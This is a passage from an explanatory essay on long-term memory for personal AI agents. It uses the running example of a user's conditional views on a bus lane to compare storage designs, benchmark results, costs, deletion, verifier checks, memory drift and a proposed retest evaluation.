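Summaries can also take some of the ten places, so the answering model may receive a summary without the messages it summarises. The summarising model receives at most 14 messages per segment, each cut to 220 characters. If Nadia put her condition at the end of a long message, the summary could omit it, though the full message would stay in the store.

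The third design stores extracted claims with provenance links, which point from each stored memory to the passages of the record it was drawn from. Nadia's store might hold "Would probably back a one-year trial if shops can still get deliveries", with a link to her September message, and "Opposes the bus lane", with a link to the November one. The representative finds the claims and can open the messages before it answers.

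A linked claim can still be wrong, and its link may leave out some of the supporting evidence. In Liu and Zhao's audit, the support missing from a note's linked passages was often elsewhere in the conversation, so a representative that opened only those passages would have rejected many sound notes.

In the fourth design, each claim is a belief with a stated standing. HabitusMem has a model write records with four fields, and for Nadia they might look like this:

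| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably back a bus lane if shops can still get deliveries | Message of September | A one-year trial | Superseded |
| Opposes the bus lane | Message of November | This bus lane | Active |

The third possible status is "retracted", for something the person has asked the system to stop using. Lu and colleagues distinguish retractions from corrections and new preferences. A correction changes what the system should believe happened, a new preference changes what the person wants now, and a retraction limits how the system may use a claim that may still be true.

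HabitusMem rebuilds its records from the raw log whenever the log or the request changes, instead of repeatedly rewriting its earlier records.

One of its test cases shows why the links and exact details matter. A user asks an agent to buy dog food without naming a brand, flavour, size or address. HabitusMem's records supply all four, each with the numbers of the messages that support it. The shop doesn't have the recorded flavour, chicken, but another record shows that the user had already put beef in the basket as the next flavour to try. The agent orders beef and succeeds in all four attempts.

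### A system that summarises only what recurs

*RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines a raw record with summaries that a model rewrites. It stores every exchange word for word and at first does nothing else with it. When a new exchange closely resembles several earlier ones (five, in one of the tests), a model sorts the group by date and writes an account of how the subject developed. The model then rereads the original exchanges to extract details the account left out.

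This protects remarks that a person makes only once. If Nadia mentions the bus lane in a single conversation, no model paraphrases her. If she talks about it every week, RecMem merges each new exchange into the existing account, which exposes it to all the errors of recursive rewriting. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an account becomes broader and more abstract as it absorbs more exchanges, and they rely on the separately stored details to compensate.

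They also tested RecMem with each layer removed. The full system, using GPT-4.1-mini, answered 81.1% of questions correctly on one benchmark. Accuracy fell to 79.9% without the accounts, 70.6% without the extracted details, and 51.9% without the raw exchanges. Part of the last drop follows from the design, since anything that never recurred exists only in the raw layer. Removing the summaries from MemFit lowered accuracy by 0.65 points, which is less than the drop from removing RecMem's accounts and too little to distinguish from chance.

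### How the systems scored

The developers of all four systems ran their own tests. The most useful comparisons are with giving the model the whole history and with plain search, which does little more than find relevant passages by similarity.

| System and answering model | Benchmark | System | Whole history | Plain search | Best rival memory tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFit, GPT-4o-mini | LongMemEval-S | 64.6% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
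| RecMem, GPT-4.1-mini | LongMemEval-S | 76.8% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| RecMem, GPT-4.1-mini | LoCoMo | 81.1% | 84.2% | 54.4% | 68.8% |
| MemMachine, GPT-5-mini | LoCoMo | 90.5% | 91.7% | – | – |
| HabitusMem, Qwen3.5 | PersonaMem-v2 | 53.7% | 56.9% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| HabitusMem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | PersonaMem-v2 | 48.4% | 52.7% | 39.1% | 43.8% |

MemFit beat its closest rival on LongMemEval-S by only one or two questions out of 500, and the rival's score came from an earlier publication. MemMachine's best-known comparison, 87.5% on LoCoMo against 75.8% for the next system, also uses a score published by the rival's developers. Wang and colleagues work for MemVerge, which makes MemMachine, and warn that settings may differ between re-run and published results.

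LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S mostly measure recall of facts, such as when someone adopted a dog. Only 30 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval-S test whether an answer reflects a preference. PersonaMem-v2 comes closer to testing memory of a person's views, because its questions depend on preferences that change or that a user has withdrawn. However, its headline score comes from multiple-choice questions, and the Qwen agent got 44.6% of them right with no memory. None of these scores measures whether a system preserved a person's hedges, such as "probably".

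HabitusMem was also tested on VitaBench 2.0, a test of tool use that shows how consistent an agent is. An agent that used a plain rewritten summary completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 7% in all four. With HabitusMem's records the figures were 56% and 13%, and with the whole history they were 59% and 13%. Nadia would probably mind if an agent gave the council her terms correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday, so a developer should test the same question more than once.

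The extra fields add little to HabitusMem's score. When Lu and colleagues trained the same model to write plain notes without evidence, scope or status, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by 1.3 and 1.9 points. The fields may still matter for questions whose answers depend on a condition, but a broad test contains few of these.

### A year of conversation

If Nadia and her representative have 50 exchanges a day at 200 tokens each, they produce 10,000 tokens a day and 3.65 million a year. At about four bytes per token, a year's record takes up roughly 15 MB, the size of a few phone photos. The search index takes more space than the text, but still very little. MemFit represents each message with 384 numbers, so at four bytes per number, the 36,500 messages in a year would need about 56 MB.

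Rereading the whole record is expensive. At the GPT-4.1-mini price that Piehl and Ye use, $0.40 per million input tokens, reading Nadia's whole year once would cost $1.46, and rereading it for each of 50 questions a day would cost $73 a day. Wang and colleagues note that some providers discount recently processed text by 50% to 90%, which could reduce this to between $7 and $37. The record would also be more than three times as long as Gemini 3's context window. In one of its tests, MemFit gives the model about 2,200 tokens per question, so Nadia's 50 questions would cost about 4 cents a day.

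Keeping the original words also means the memory takes less work to build, because no model has to process each message as it arrives. In tests on the ten LoCoMo conversations, MemFit took 16 minutes to build its memory, nearly all of it spent writing summaries. Mem0, which extracts and updates facts, took almost 14 hours. Answering questions costs more with MemFit, because original messages are longer than extracted facts. Its total cost was $1.53, slightly more than the $1.46 for LightMem, an efficient system that condenses conversations.

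HabitusMem does even more of its work when a question arrives. On PersonaMem-v2, its writer needed about 17 seconds of computing time on one graphics processor for each new request. A representative could wait that long before writing to the council, but it would be slow in conversation.

These savings come from leaving out almost everything. MemFit's 2,200 tokens are 0.06% of Nadia's year, so what her representative sees depends on the search. The benchmarks use much shorter histories. A LoCoMo conversation averages 16,000 tokens, less than two days of Nadia's conversations, and a LongMemEval-S history covers less than two weeks. Using the whole history beat RecMem on LoCoMo but did much worse than RecMem on LongMemEval-S. If that pattern holds, search should matter even more over a year, but there is also far more to search through.

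### When the search misses something

An agent can have all the evidence on record and still answer wrongly if its search returns only part of it. Piehl and Ye measured how often MemFit's ten results included every message needed. They did 82% of the time for questions that one session could answer, but only 26% of the time for questions that combined facts from several sessions. For the latter, the results included at least one needed message 81% of the time. Partial evidence is risky because it looks sufficient. If the representative sees only Nadia's September remark, they have no sign that anything is missing.

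Searching more than once can help. MemMachine has an optional mode in which a model splits a question into parts, or searches up to three times and uses each result to phrase the next search. The mode raised accuracy from 91.2% to 93.2% on a test of chained factual questions, but made no real difference on LoCoMo. Retrieving more material helps less reliably. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of results from 20 to 30, GPT-5's accuracy on LongMemEval-S rose from 87.0% to 91.2%, but it fell to 89.0% with 50. The smaller GPT-5-mini still performed well with as many as 100.

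They also noticed that the search favoured the assistant's messages over the user's, because the assistant's were longer and had more sentences that could match. Adding the word "user" to the start of each search raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. The bias is a more serious problem for a representative than one would guess from that figure. If Nadia wrote one sentence about the bus lane and her representative drafted a two-page letter about it, a search could return the letter and miss the sentence. Every stored passage should be labelled with its author, and a search for her views should start with her own words.

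### Old words and changed minds

Piehl and Ye's own results give reason to doubt their claim that leaving contradictions in the store "costs nothing". They argue that a search that finds an old statement tends to find the newer one too. MemGallery, a benchmark of conversations with images, has 81 questions that require the most recent of several conflicting statements. On these questions, the version of MemFit with the best overall result scored 39 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. A-MEM and MemoryOS, which do rewrite their memories, scored 45 and 50. All three systems used the same small model to answer.

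Stronger models can do much better. With GPT-5-mini, MemMachine answered 96% of LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts correctly. But those questions are about facts with a clear latest value, such as a new address. Suppose Nadia praised the bus lane in 20 messages over the summer, then turned against it in one message in November. A search that returns ten messages could return only praise, and even if it included the November message, a model might treat that message as an exception.

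Status labels address this directly, and Lu and colleagues tested them on ten short invented conversations for each kind of change. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, both agents answered nine of the ten questions correctly. In another test, the user was alone but had a preference that applied only when a partner was present. The Qwen agent answered all ten of these questions correctly and the DeepSeek agent answered two, although every record included this condition.

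The two agents handled withdrawn preferences worst. HabitusMem marked the preference as retracted in all ten conversations, but one agent respected the retraction in only one conversation and the other in only two. Since a correct label is not enough, it would be safer for ordinary software to remove the record of anything a person has withdrawn before the agent sees it.

Labels also depend on which parts of the history the labelling model receives. On PersonaMem-v2, HabitusMem's writer received only the beginning of each history, typically about 7,000 of 32,000 tokens. With that setting, it could mark Nadia's September view as active because her November message came too late in the log to be included. On VitaBench 2.0, the writer also received the most recent conversations, which suits a representative better.

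### Tone, setting and audience

An exact quotation can mislead too. Suppose a friend complains about traffic and Nadia replies, "Oh, definitely, let's run a bus lane through the butcher's as well." Read alone, her reply could pass for support. The neighbouring messages help show what she meant, and they also help with ordinary replies such as "Yes, the second one". When Piehl and Ye removed neighbouring messages, accuracy on LoCoMo fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the answering model.

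A few neighbouring messages won't reveal a joke that began an hour earlier, and a transcript of speech loses the tone of voice. If a record stores only the speaker and the date, a reader also can't tell why Nadia spoke so differently to her friend and to the greengrocer. MemMachine lets developers attach other labels to each message, so a representative could record who Nadia was talking to and whether the setting was a private chat, a public meeting or a form.

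An agent that has the right passage and its context can still apply the words too widely, as the experiments with transcripts of file deletions showed. Keeping the raw record still helps, because an auditor needs it to check the agent's note against its sources and find the mistake.

### What a full log exposes

A complete record of Nadia's conversations includes not only her views on buses but also her finances, her father's health and her opinions of the neighbours, none of whom agreed to be in it. Piehl and Ye warn that detailed search over such a record could be used for tracking or profiling. They recommend limiting how long a system keeps messages, controlling who can read them, and deleting them when the user asks.

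The record can also preserve false claims. If someone forwards Nadia an email claiming that she supports a permanent bus lane, the system stores it like any other text, and a later search may return it as evidence of her view. A word-for-word record protects against this only if the system labels who wrote the email and the agent checks the label.

Running the memory on Nadia's own equipment would keep the log away from outside companies. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of open software such as MemMachine, and suggest that a system could store memories locally and send only anonymised or aggregated queries to an outside model. Sending only such queries is hard for a representative, because the model needs Nadia's words about the bus lane to state her terms on it, and a few details about her street and her father's clinic could easily identify her.

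A summary has the advantage of revealing less than the full record. One compromise is to let the representative search the full record privately but give it only approved statements when it writes to other people. Another is to delete old conversations after a fixed period and keep only the passages that support current claims. Nadia would lose some context, but she would still have evidence for the remaining notes.

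### Deleting a conversation and everything made from it

If Nadia deletes the September conversation, her words may survive in a summary, a profile entry, a reflection and a draft letter. In a system like MemMachine, they could also survive as separately indexed sentences. If the representative still has a note that she "would accept a one-year trial", deleting the chat has removed only the evidence for that claim.

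This can happen with Claude's newer memory design, which keeps the notes until the user also deletes them. A user who doesn't know this could reasonably think Claude no longer has the information.

When the person deletes a passage, the system must delete or rebuild every memory that draws on it, directly or through other memories. A rebuilt memory must use only the remaining record, because including the old memory in the input could bring back the deleted information.

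How much work this takes depends on the design. Piehl and Ye point out that MemFit would have to remove the message from both of its search indexes and summarise the segment again. HabitusMem's only lasting memory is the log and saved copies of recent answers to the same request, so removing the message and clearing those copies should be enough. RecMem would have to rebuild any account that drew on the message. A system that has only rewritten notes can't remove the effect of one conversation from them. It would have to rewrite them from the rest of the raw record, and if it hasn't kept that, the only sure method is to delete all the notes.

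Provenance links make the search for copies practical only if the links are complete. If a user deletes a passage that a note relies on but doesn't cite, a system that follows only the citations will keep the note. Rebuilding everything written after the deleted conversation would be safer, and it is affordable for one person's notes if the company does it overnight.

Deleting a preference from memory can make it harder for an assistant to avoid bringing it up again. In one of HabitusMem's test cases, a user asks the assistant to forget that they prefer modernist architecture to colonial styles. The memory keeps a record of the preference, marked as retracted, and the agent uses it to reject three suggestions that mention modernism in different words. Lu and colleagues point out that a memory without the record couldn't have recognised them. Keeping the record helps if the user only wanted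 the assistant to stop bringing the subject up, but not if they wanted the information deleted.

A representative should ask what a person means by "forget". If Nadia says "forget what I said about the bus lane", she may want the representative to stop using the remark or to erase it. If she wants it to stop using the remark, it can keep the record with a label and make sure that no agent acts on it. If she wants the remark erased, it has to delete the message and every copy it can reach, and tell her about any it can't remove, such as a profile she has exported to another company's assistant or a letter the council already has.

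## Checking and correcting what is written

Suppose Nadia mentions in August that a late bus made her father miss a clinic appointment. In September she makes her remark about the bus lane, and a model proposes this note: "Nadia supports the bus lane because a late bus made her father miss his appointment." The note omits all her qualifiers and adds a reason she never gave. The memory system could catch these errors before storing the note, when a model next rewrites it, or in a scheduled check. If it doesn't, Nadia could catch them herself.

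### Before the system stores a note

The simplest check uses a second model, called the verifier, to test whether some evidence from the record supports the note. Liu and Zhao tried three open models as verifiers on the 391 notes from their audit that had settled labels. The record supported 313 of these notes but not the other 78.

Each verifier worked in three settings. In the first, it received only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second added passages from the audit's keyword search, and the third also added a list of the claims in the note.

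| Verifier | What it received | Unsupported notes admitted | Supported notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list of claims | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list of claims | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% |
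| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history and list of claims | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Giving the models more of the history mainly helped them keep supported notes that had incomplete citations. Gemma kept 58% of these notes when given only the cited passages and 96% when given more. But Gemma and Llama also accepted more unsupported notes with the extra history. Qwen's apparent improvement could easily be chance, because it is based on only a few notes.

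Without any check, 20% of the stored notes would be unsupported. With these verifiers, the share would still be 14% to 19%. The best verifier, Gemma with the list of claims, would block 32 of the 78 unsupported notes and 19 of the 313 supported ones.

Asking for more detailed checks can make a verifier reject good notes. Liu and Zhao kept a set of supported notes unchanged but added four more claims, all true, to the verifier's list. The share of notes accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but barely changed with Qwen, from 99.4% to 98.1%. Qwen's confidence also fell for almost every note, but rarely by enough to change its decision.

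The extra claims came from other notes on the same conversation, but the verifier's evidence did not change. If that evidence didn't cover the extra claims, a "no" from Gemma was partly justified, so the experiment may overstate how much the length of the list matters.

If length does matter, careful notes would be at a disadvantage. "Nadia would probably back a one-year trial if shops can still get deliveries" contains a hedge, a time limit and a condition for the verifier to check, while "Nadia supports the bus lane" has none of these. A verifier that behaves like Gemma might reject the accurate note and store the misleading one.

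### Why true facts can hide a false connection

A verifier that searches the record for the missed appointment will find it, along with Nadia's qualified support for the bus lane. The record contains no evidence for or against a connection between the two. The missed appointment is also a plausible reason for her support, since many people would support a bus lane after an experience like that.

Liu and Zhao tested this with 70 sets of matched examples that varied the evidence for each note. When the relevant facts were spread across a conversation, Qwen caught only 9% of the false notes when it judged each note as a whole, and 11% when it had a list of claims. The researchers then replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of the same length, in the same places. This reduced the share of false notes that Qwen accepted from 88% with either method to 10% when it judged the whole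 note and zero when it had the list.

This suggests that the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem. Qwen also rejected most notes once the researchers removed all support for them, and it nearly always took account of explicit corrections. It mostly went wrong when the evidence made a false conclusion look likely.

Splitting a note into separate facts can make unsupported connections harder to catch, because the word that connects the facts disappears. In a separate test on 512 notes, checking facts one at a time caught 16.5% of unsupported connections with Qwen and none with Gemma, while judging the whole note caught 61% with Qwen and 94% with Gemma. Another method, which turned each note into questions about who did what, caught 97.5% with Gemma but also rejected about four in five valid notes that drew on several passages. A method that works with one model can fail badly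 with another, so developers have to test the method with the model they will use.

It may be easier to prevent these connections than to catch them. The writing model could store the appointment and the bus-lane remark as two notes, and connect them only if Nadia does.

### Asking the verifier several times

Another approach is to repeat the check and average the scores. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model scores a statement five times, from 0 to 1, on how well the context supports it. The system stores the statement if the average is at least 0.7.

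They tested this on two sets of existing conversations, to which they added equal numbers of true and false statements. Each false statement changed one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. With the main model, the share of false statements among those stored fell from 50% to 34% in the first set and 37% in the second. With three other models, it fell to between 19% and 40%. But the main model also rejected 42% of the true statements in the first set. Zhang and Li attribute this to facts that people had only implied or had spread over many messages, as they often do when expressing their views.

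Asking the model for more scores barely helped. On simpler, artificial examples, going from one score to ten raised the share of stored statements that were correct by 1 or 2 points at most. A model that misreads a passage once will often misread it the same way again.

This check could also reinforce an old mistake. In the conversation tests, the system looked for supporting context in the agent's own memory, where the researchers had already placed the correct facts. Nadia's representative may not have the correct facts in its memory. If its memory already contains the invented reason about her father, the system could treat that as support for a new note that gives the same reason.

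### When a model rewrites the note

A check on a rewrite has to compare the memory before and after. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, train a small model to make better edits by scoring each one. Their verifier, another language model, receives the new material, the edits, and the memory entries that the edits affect. It judges three things:

- **Coverage:** whether the new memory keeps the important information from the new material.
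- **Preservation:** whether valid older information survives, unless there is a good reason to remove it.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the new material or the previous memory supports everything the edit added or changed.

The verifier combines these into a score from 0 to 1. During training, the model proposes eight different updates from the same starting memory and the same new material. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.15, those two updates become a training pair. The model then learns to prefer the better one by minimising this loss:

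loss = −log σ(β × (Δ − Δ_ref))

Here Δ measures how much more likely the model is to write the better update than the worse one, and Δ_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between Δ and Δ_ref counts. The loss falls as the model favours the better update more strongly than the reference model does. The verifier's score is also a small part of the reward for each update, alongside larger rewards for valid edits and correct final answers.

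Comparing updates in pairs seems to help. On held-out tasks, the full method scored 66.3, compared with 60.3 when the verifier's score was used only as a reward, without the pairs, and 58.7 when the reward left out the verifier's score. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model learned to classify texts from labelled examples, which has little to do with remembering a person.

Yang and colleagues compared their system with other trained memory agents and with commercial products. It averaged 65.7 on MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tasks, compared with 59.2 for Mem-α, a trained agent built on the same small model. On HaluMem, which is closer to personal memory, its combined score for finding the right facts and avoiding wrong ones was 69.5, compared with 57.3 for Mem0. But it still missed 49% of the updates it should have made. A representative that missed updates at that rate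 might well have missed Nadia's change of mind in November.

The paper also reports that the system hallucinated in about 0.01% of updates, compared with about 0.02% for the best alternative. Omissions were much more common, at 8%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted only major errors, those likely to harm later answers, so it could easily have treated a missing "probably" as minor. These rates are therefore compatible with the much higher error rate in Liu and Zhao's audit.

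The definition of faithfulness is a bigger problem for a memory that a model rewrites many times. Once the invented reason is in Nadia's memory, the previous memory counts as support for it, so a rewrite that repeats it passes. A rewrite that removes it might lose points for preservation, because the verifier has no passage showing that the reason was false. Giving the verifier the raw passages behind each old entry would fix this, though it would have more to read.

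### Errors already in the previous memory

Choi and colleagues deal directly with errors of this kind. They use the term self-consistency bias for the survival of a claim that was already wrong when the update began, as with the metal pot in their simulated laboratory. They tested four additions to the training of an agent that rewrites its memory after every action. Each rewarded the model's internal representation of the memory for a different property:

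- It contains enough information to predict a training reward linked to progress on the task.
- It contains enough information to predict what comes next.
- It is close in meaning to a correct reference memory.
- It changes little when the researchers tamper with the previous memory.

For the last property, they deleted a sentence from the old memory, swapped an object or place for another, or inserted a new statement. They then penalised the model if its representation of the new memory changed more than the old memory had.

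On unfamiliar tasks in the simulated laboratory, the agent scored 45.2 with ordinary training. The first addition raised the score to 49.0 and the fourth raised it to 48.6, but the second lowered it to 44.5 and the third to 40.9. With all four, the agent scored 47.7. In a simulated household, the first addition raised the success rate from 92.5% to 95.5%, or four more tasks out of 134.

These scores show the agent did its tasks somewhat better, but Choi and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the four additions reduced inherited errors. They recommend measuring how many false claims and how many true ones survive, so that a model can't score well just by forgetting. To test Nadia's representative, a developer could plant ten false notes among 50 true ones, run 20 updates, and count how many of each are left.

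### Checking on a schedule

A system can run checks overnight or once a month that would be too slow during a conversation. The most direct check is to rebuild the notes from the raw record without using the old notes. Hiding the old lessons made a large difference in the puzzle experiments of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The system can then compare the new notes with the old ones and look up the original passages wherever the two differ. For example, if the new note gives no reason for Nadia's support, the system can check the old note's reason against the record and find that it was invented.

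At the price used earlier, rereading a full year of Nadia's conversations every month would cost less than $20 a year. The system could also rebuild its memory one subject at a time, but it would then depend on its search to find every relevant passage.

But a rebuild can repeat the original mistake, because the same model would read the same conversations from August and September and might infer the same reason. Agreement between the old and new notes is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A different model might make different mistakes, but Liu and Zhao's figures don't show whether their three verifiers were wrong about the same notes.

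Lam and colleagues suggest regularly checking the memory against an unaltered log as part of a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which they propose without experiments. Their limit on total drift assumes that each correction leaves only a small error, but they don't specify a correction method that would achieve this.

They propose to measure drift as:

drift = 1 − similarity(E(memory), E(record))

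E turns a text into an embedding, and the similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Ideally the record is a perfectly accurate account, but in practice it is the log. The measure takes little computation, and it would probably detect a note about the bus lane turning into one about boilers.

Embedding similarity could easily miss the errors that matter most to Nadia. "Nadia supports the bus lane if shops can still get deliveries" and "Nadia supports the bus lane" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The same is true of two sentences that differ only in saying "supports" or "opposes". Choi and colleagues cite MATCHA, a 2026 study that found embedding similarity can overlook contradictions. The measure can also raise false alarms, because a short, accurate note about buses may score as very different from a log that is mostly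 about other things. Counting unsupported claims and missing qualifiers would be slower but much closer to what drift means here.

SSGM would also check each new memory against a set of protected core facts and reject any that contradicts them. This would have caught few of the errors in Liu and Zhao's audit, where the record rarely contradicted a note outright. The invented reason about Nadia's father, for example, contradicts nothing. The rule could also block true updates. If "Nadia supports the bus lane" were a core fact, the system would reject her November message. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this danger, giving the example of a user who changes address, and say that telling drift from a real change is still an open problem.

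Under the proposal, the system would also retire memories that it hasn't retrieved for a long time. A representative could then keep a false note because it uses the note every week, and lose a true remark about something the council hasn't asked about.

### Asking the person

Nadia can settle questions that checking the record can't, such as whether her father's appointment is her reason. But there is little evidence on how well people correct stored profiles. One interview study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), asked people whether they noticed changes to a chatbot's memory and what they did about them. Their answers can reveal habits, but not how many errors people miss.

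People also edit memories for reasons other than accuracy. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, several participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that they wouldn't come up again. One wanted to keep everything, and another wanted to block some memories for a while and restore them later. So Nadia might delete an accurate note about her father's appointment because it upsets her. A system should ask whether a deleted note was wrong, out of date or just unwelcome before it draws any conclusion from the deletion.

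Reviewing notes also takes effort. The ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues had about 32 saved memories each. At ten seconds a note, Nadia could read that many in about five minutes. She might do this once, but probably not every week, and after a few reviews without finding a mistake, she would likely skim.

Asking her about a note makes more sense when the representative is about to rely on it for something irreversible. Before a vote, it could write: "In September you said you'd probably back a one-year trial. The council is now proposing a permanent lane. What should I do?" The system could also show her the notes the model marks as inferred, although the model may not mark every inference it makes.

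The wording of a question affects the answer. A fluent note is easy to approve, and readers in the relay experiments found some rewritten texts more credible than the originals. If the representative shows Nadia its note and asks "Is this right?", she may agree because the reason sounds sensible. If it first asks "Why do you support the bus lane?", she has to give her own reason. It can then use the provenance link to show her the note beside her original words.

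Even a clear correction can disappear later. Suppose Nadia says, "My dad has nothing to do with it", and the system edits her profile. If the invented reason also appears in a draft letter, the next rewrite could copy it back into the profile. Rebuilding the profile from the raw record could also bring it back if the system stored her correction only in the profile. The correction should go into the record as a dated statement, and every rebuild should include it. After each rewrite, the system can check that the profile still reflects all her past corrections.

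Indirect corrections are easier to lose. Sun and colleagues' rule keeps any entry that isn't directly contradicted. They chose it to imitate a tendency in deployed systems. If Nadia just says, "It's more about congestion, really," a model following that rule could add congestion as a second reason and keep her father as the first.

### A proposed test: ask the same questions again

The test proposed below measures whether an agent can still answer for a person after its memory of them has been rewritten many times. It uses the same kind of ceiling as the digital-twin experiments.

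1. A developer writes about 40 questions on subjects that Nadia has discussed. Some of them depend on her conditions, such as whether she would accept a lane that bans daytime deliveries.
2. Nadia answers them, and says how sure she is on a scale from 0 to 10. She doesn't see the agent's notes or answers.
3. The agent answers the same questions from its current memory. The same model also answers them from the raw record, and then with no information about Nadia. It can always reply that it would have to ask her.
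4. Two weeks later, Nadia answers the questions again.

Her answers stay out of the agent's memory until the test is over. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Who answered | Matches with Nadia's first answers |
|---|---|
| Nadia, two weeks later | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Model with the raw record | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Model with its current memory | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Model with no information about her | 22 of 40 (55%) |

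Dividing the agent's 70% by Nadia's own 85% gives 82%, which sounds good. But the model got 55% right without knowing anything about her. A fairer score is the share of the possible improvement that the memory achieved:

score = (agent − no information) / (Nadia's retest − no information)

For the current memory, this is (70 − 55) / (85 − 55), or 50%. For the raw record, it is 83%. The gap estimates how much the agent loses by using the stored memory instead of the raw record, and if it widens from one test to the next, the memory is probably drifting. With only 40 questions, the margin of error on the agent's 70% is about 14 points either way, so a developer would need to combine results from many users to measure a gap of this size.

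The answers about certainty can reveal a consistent bias. If agents on average report their users as two points surer than the users say they are, the memory system is overstating how firmly people hold their views. A simple count of matching answers could miss this.

An agent can match Nadia's answers more often than she matches them herself. Suppose she gives her usual answer to each question 80% of the time. Her two sets of answers would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always gave her usual answer would match 80% of the time. A low retest score can also mean that she changed her mind during the two weeks, so the developer should ask her about the answers that differ.

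The questions can also influence Nadia. She may never have thought about a ban on daytime deliveries until it came up in the test, so later rounds should mix old questions with new ones. Some questions should also ask for her reasons, because an agent that has wrongly recorded that she supports the bus lane for her father's sake could still get every yes-or-no question right.
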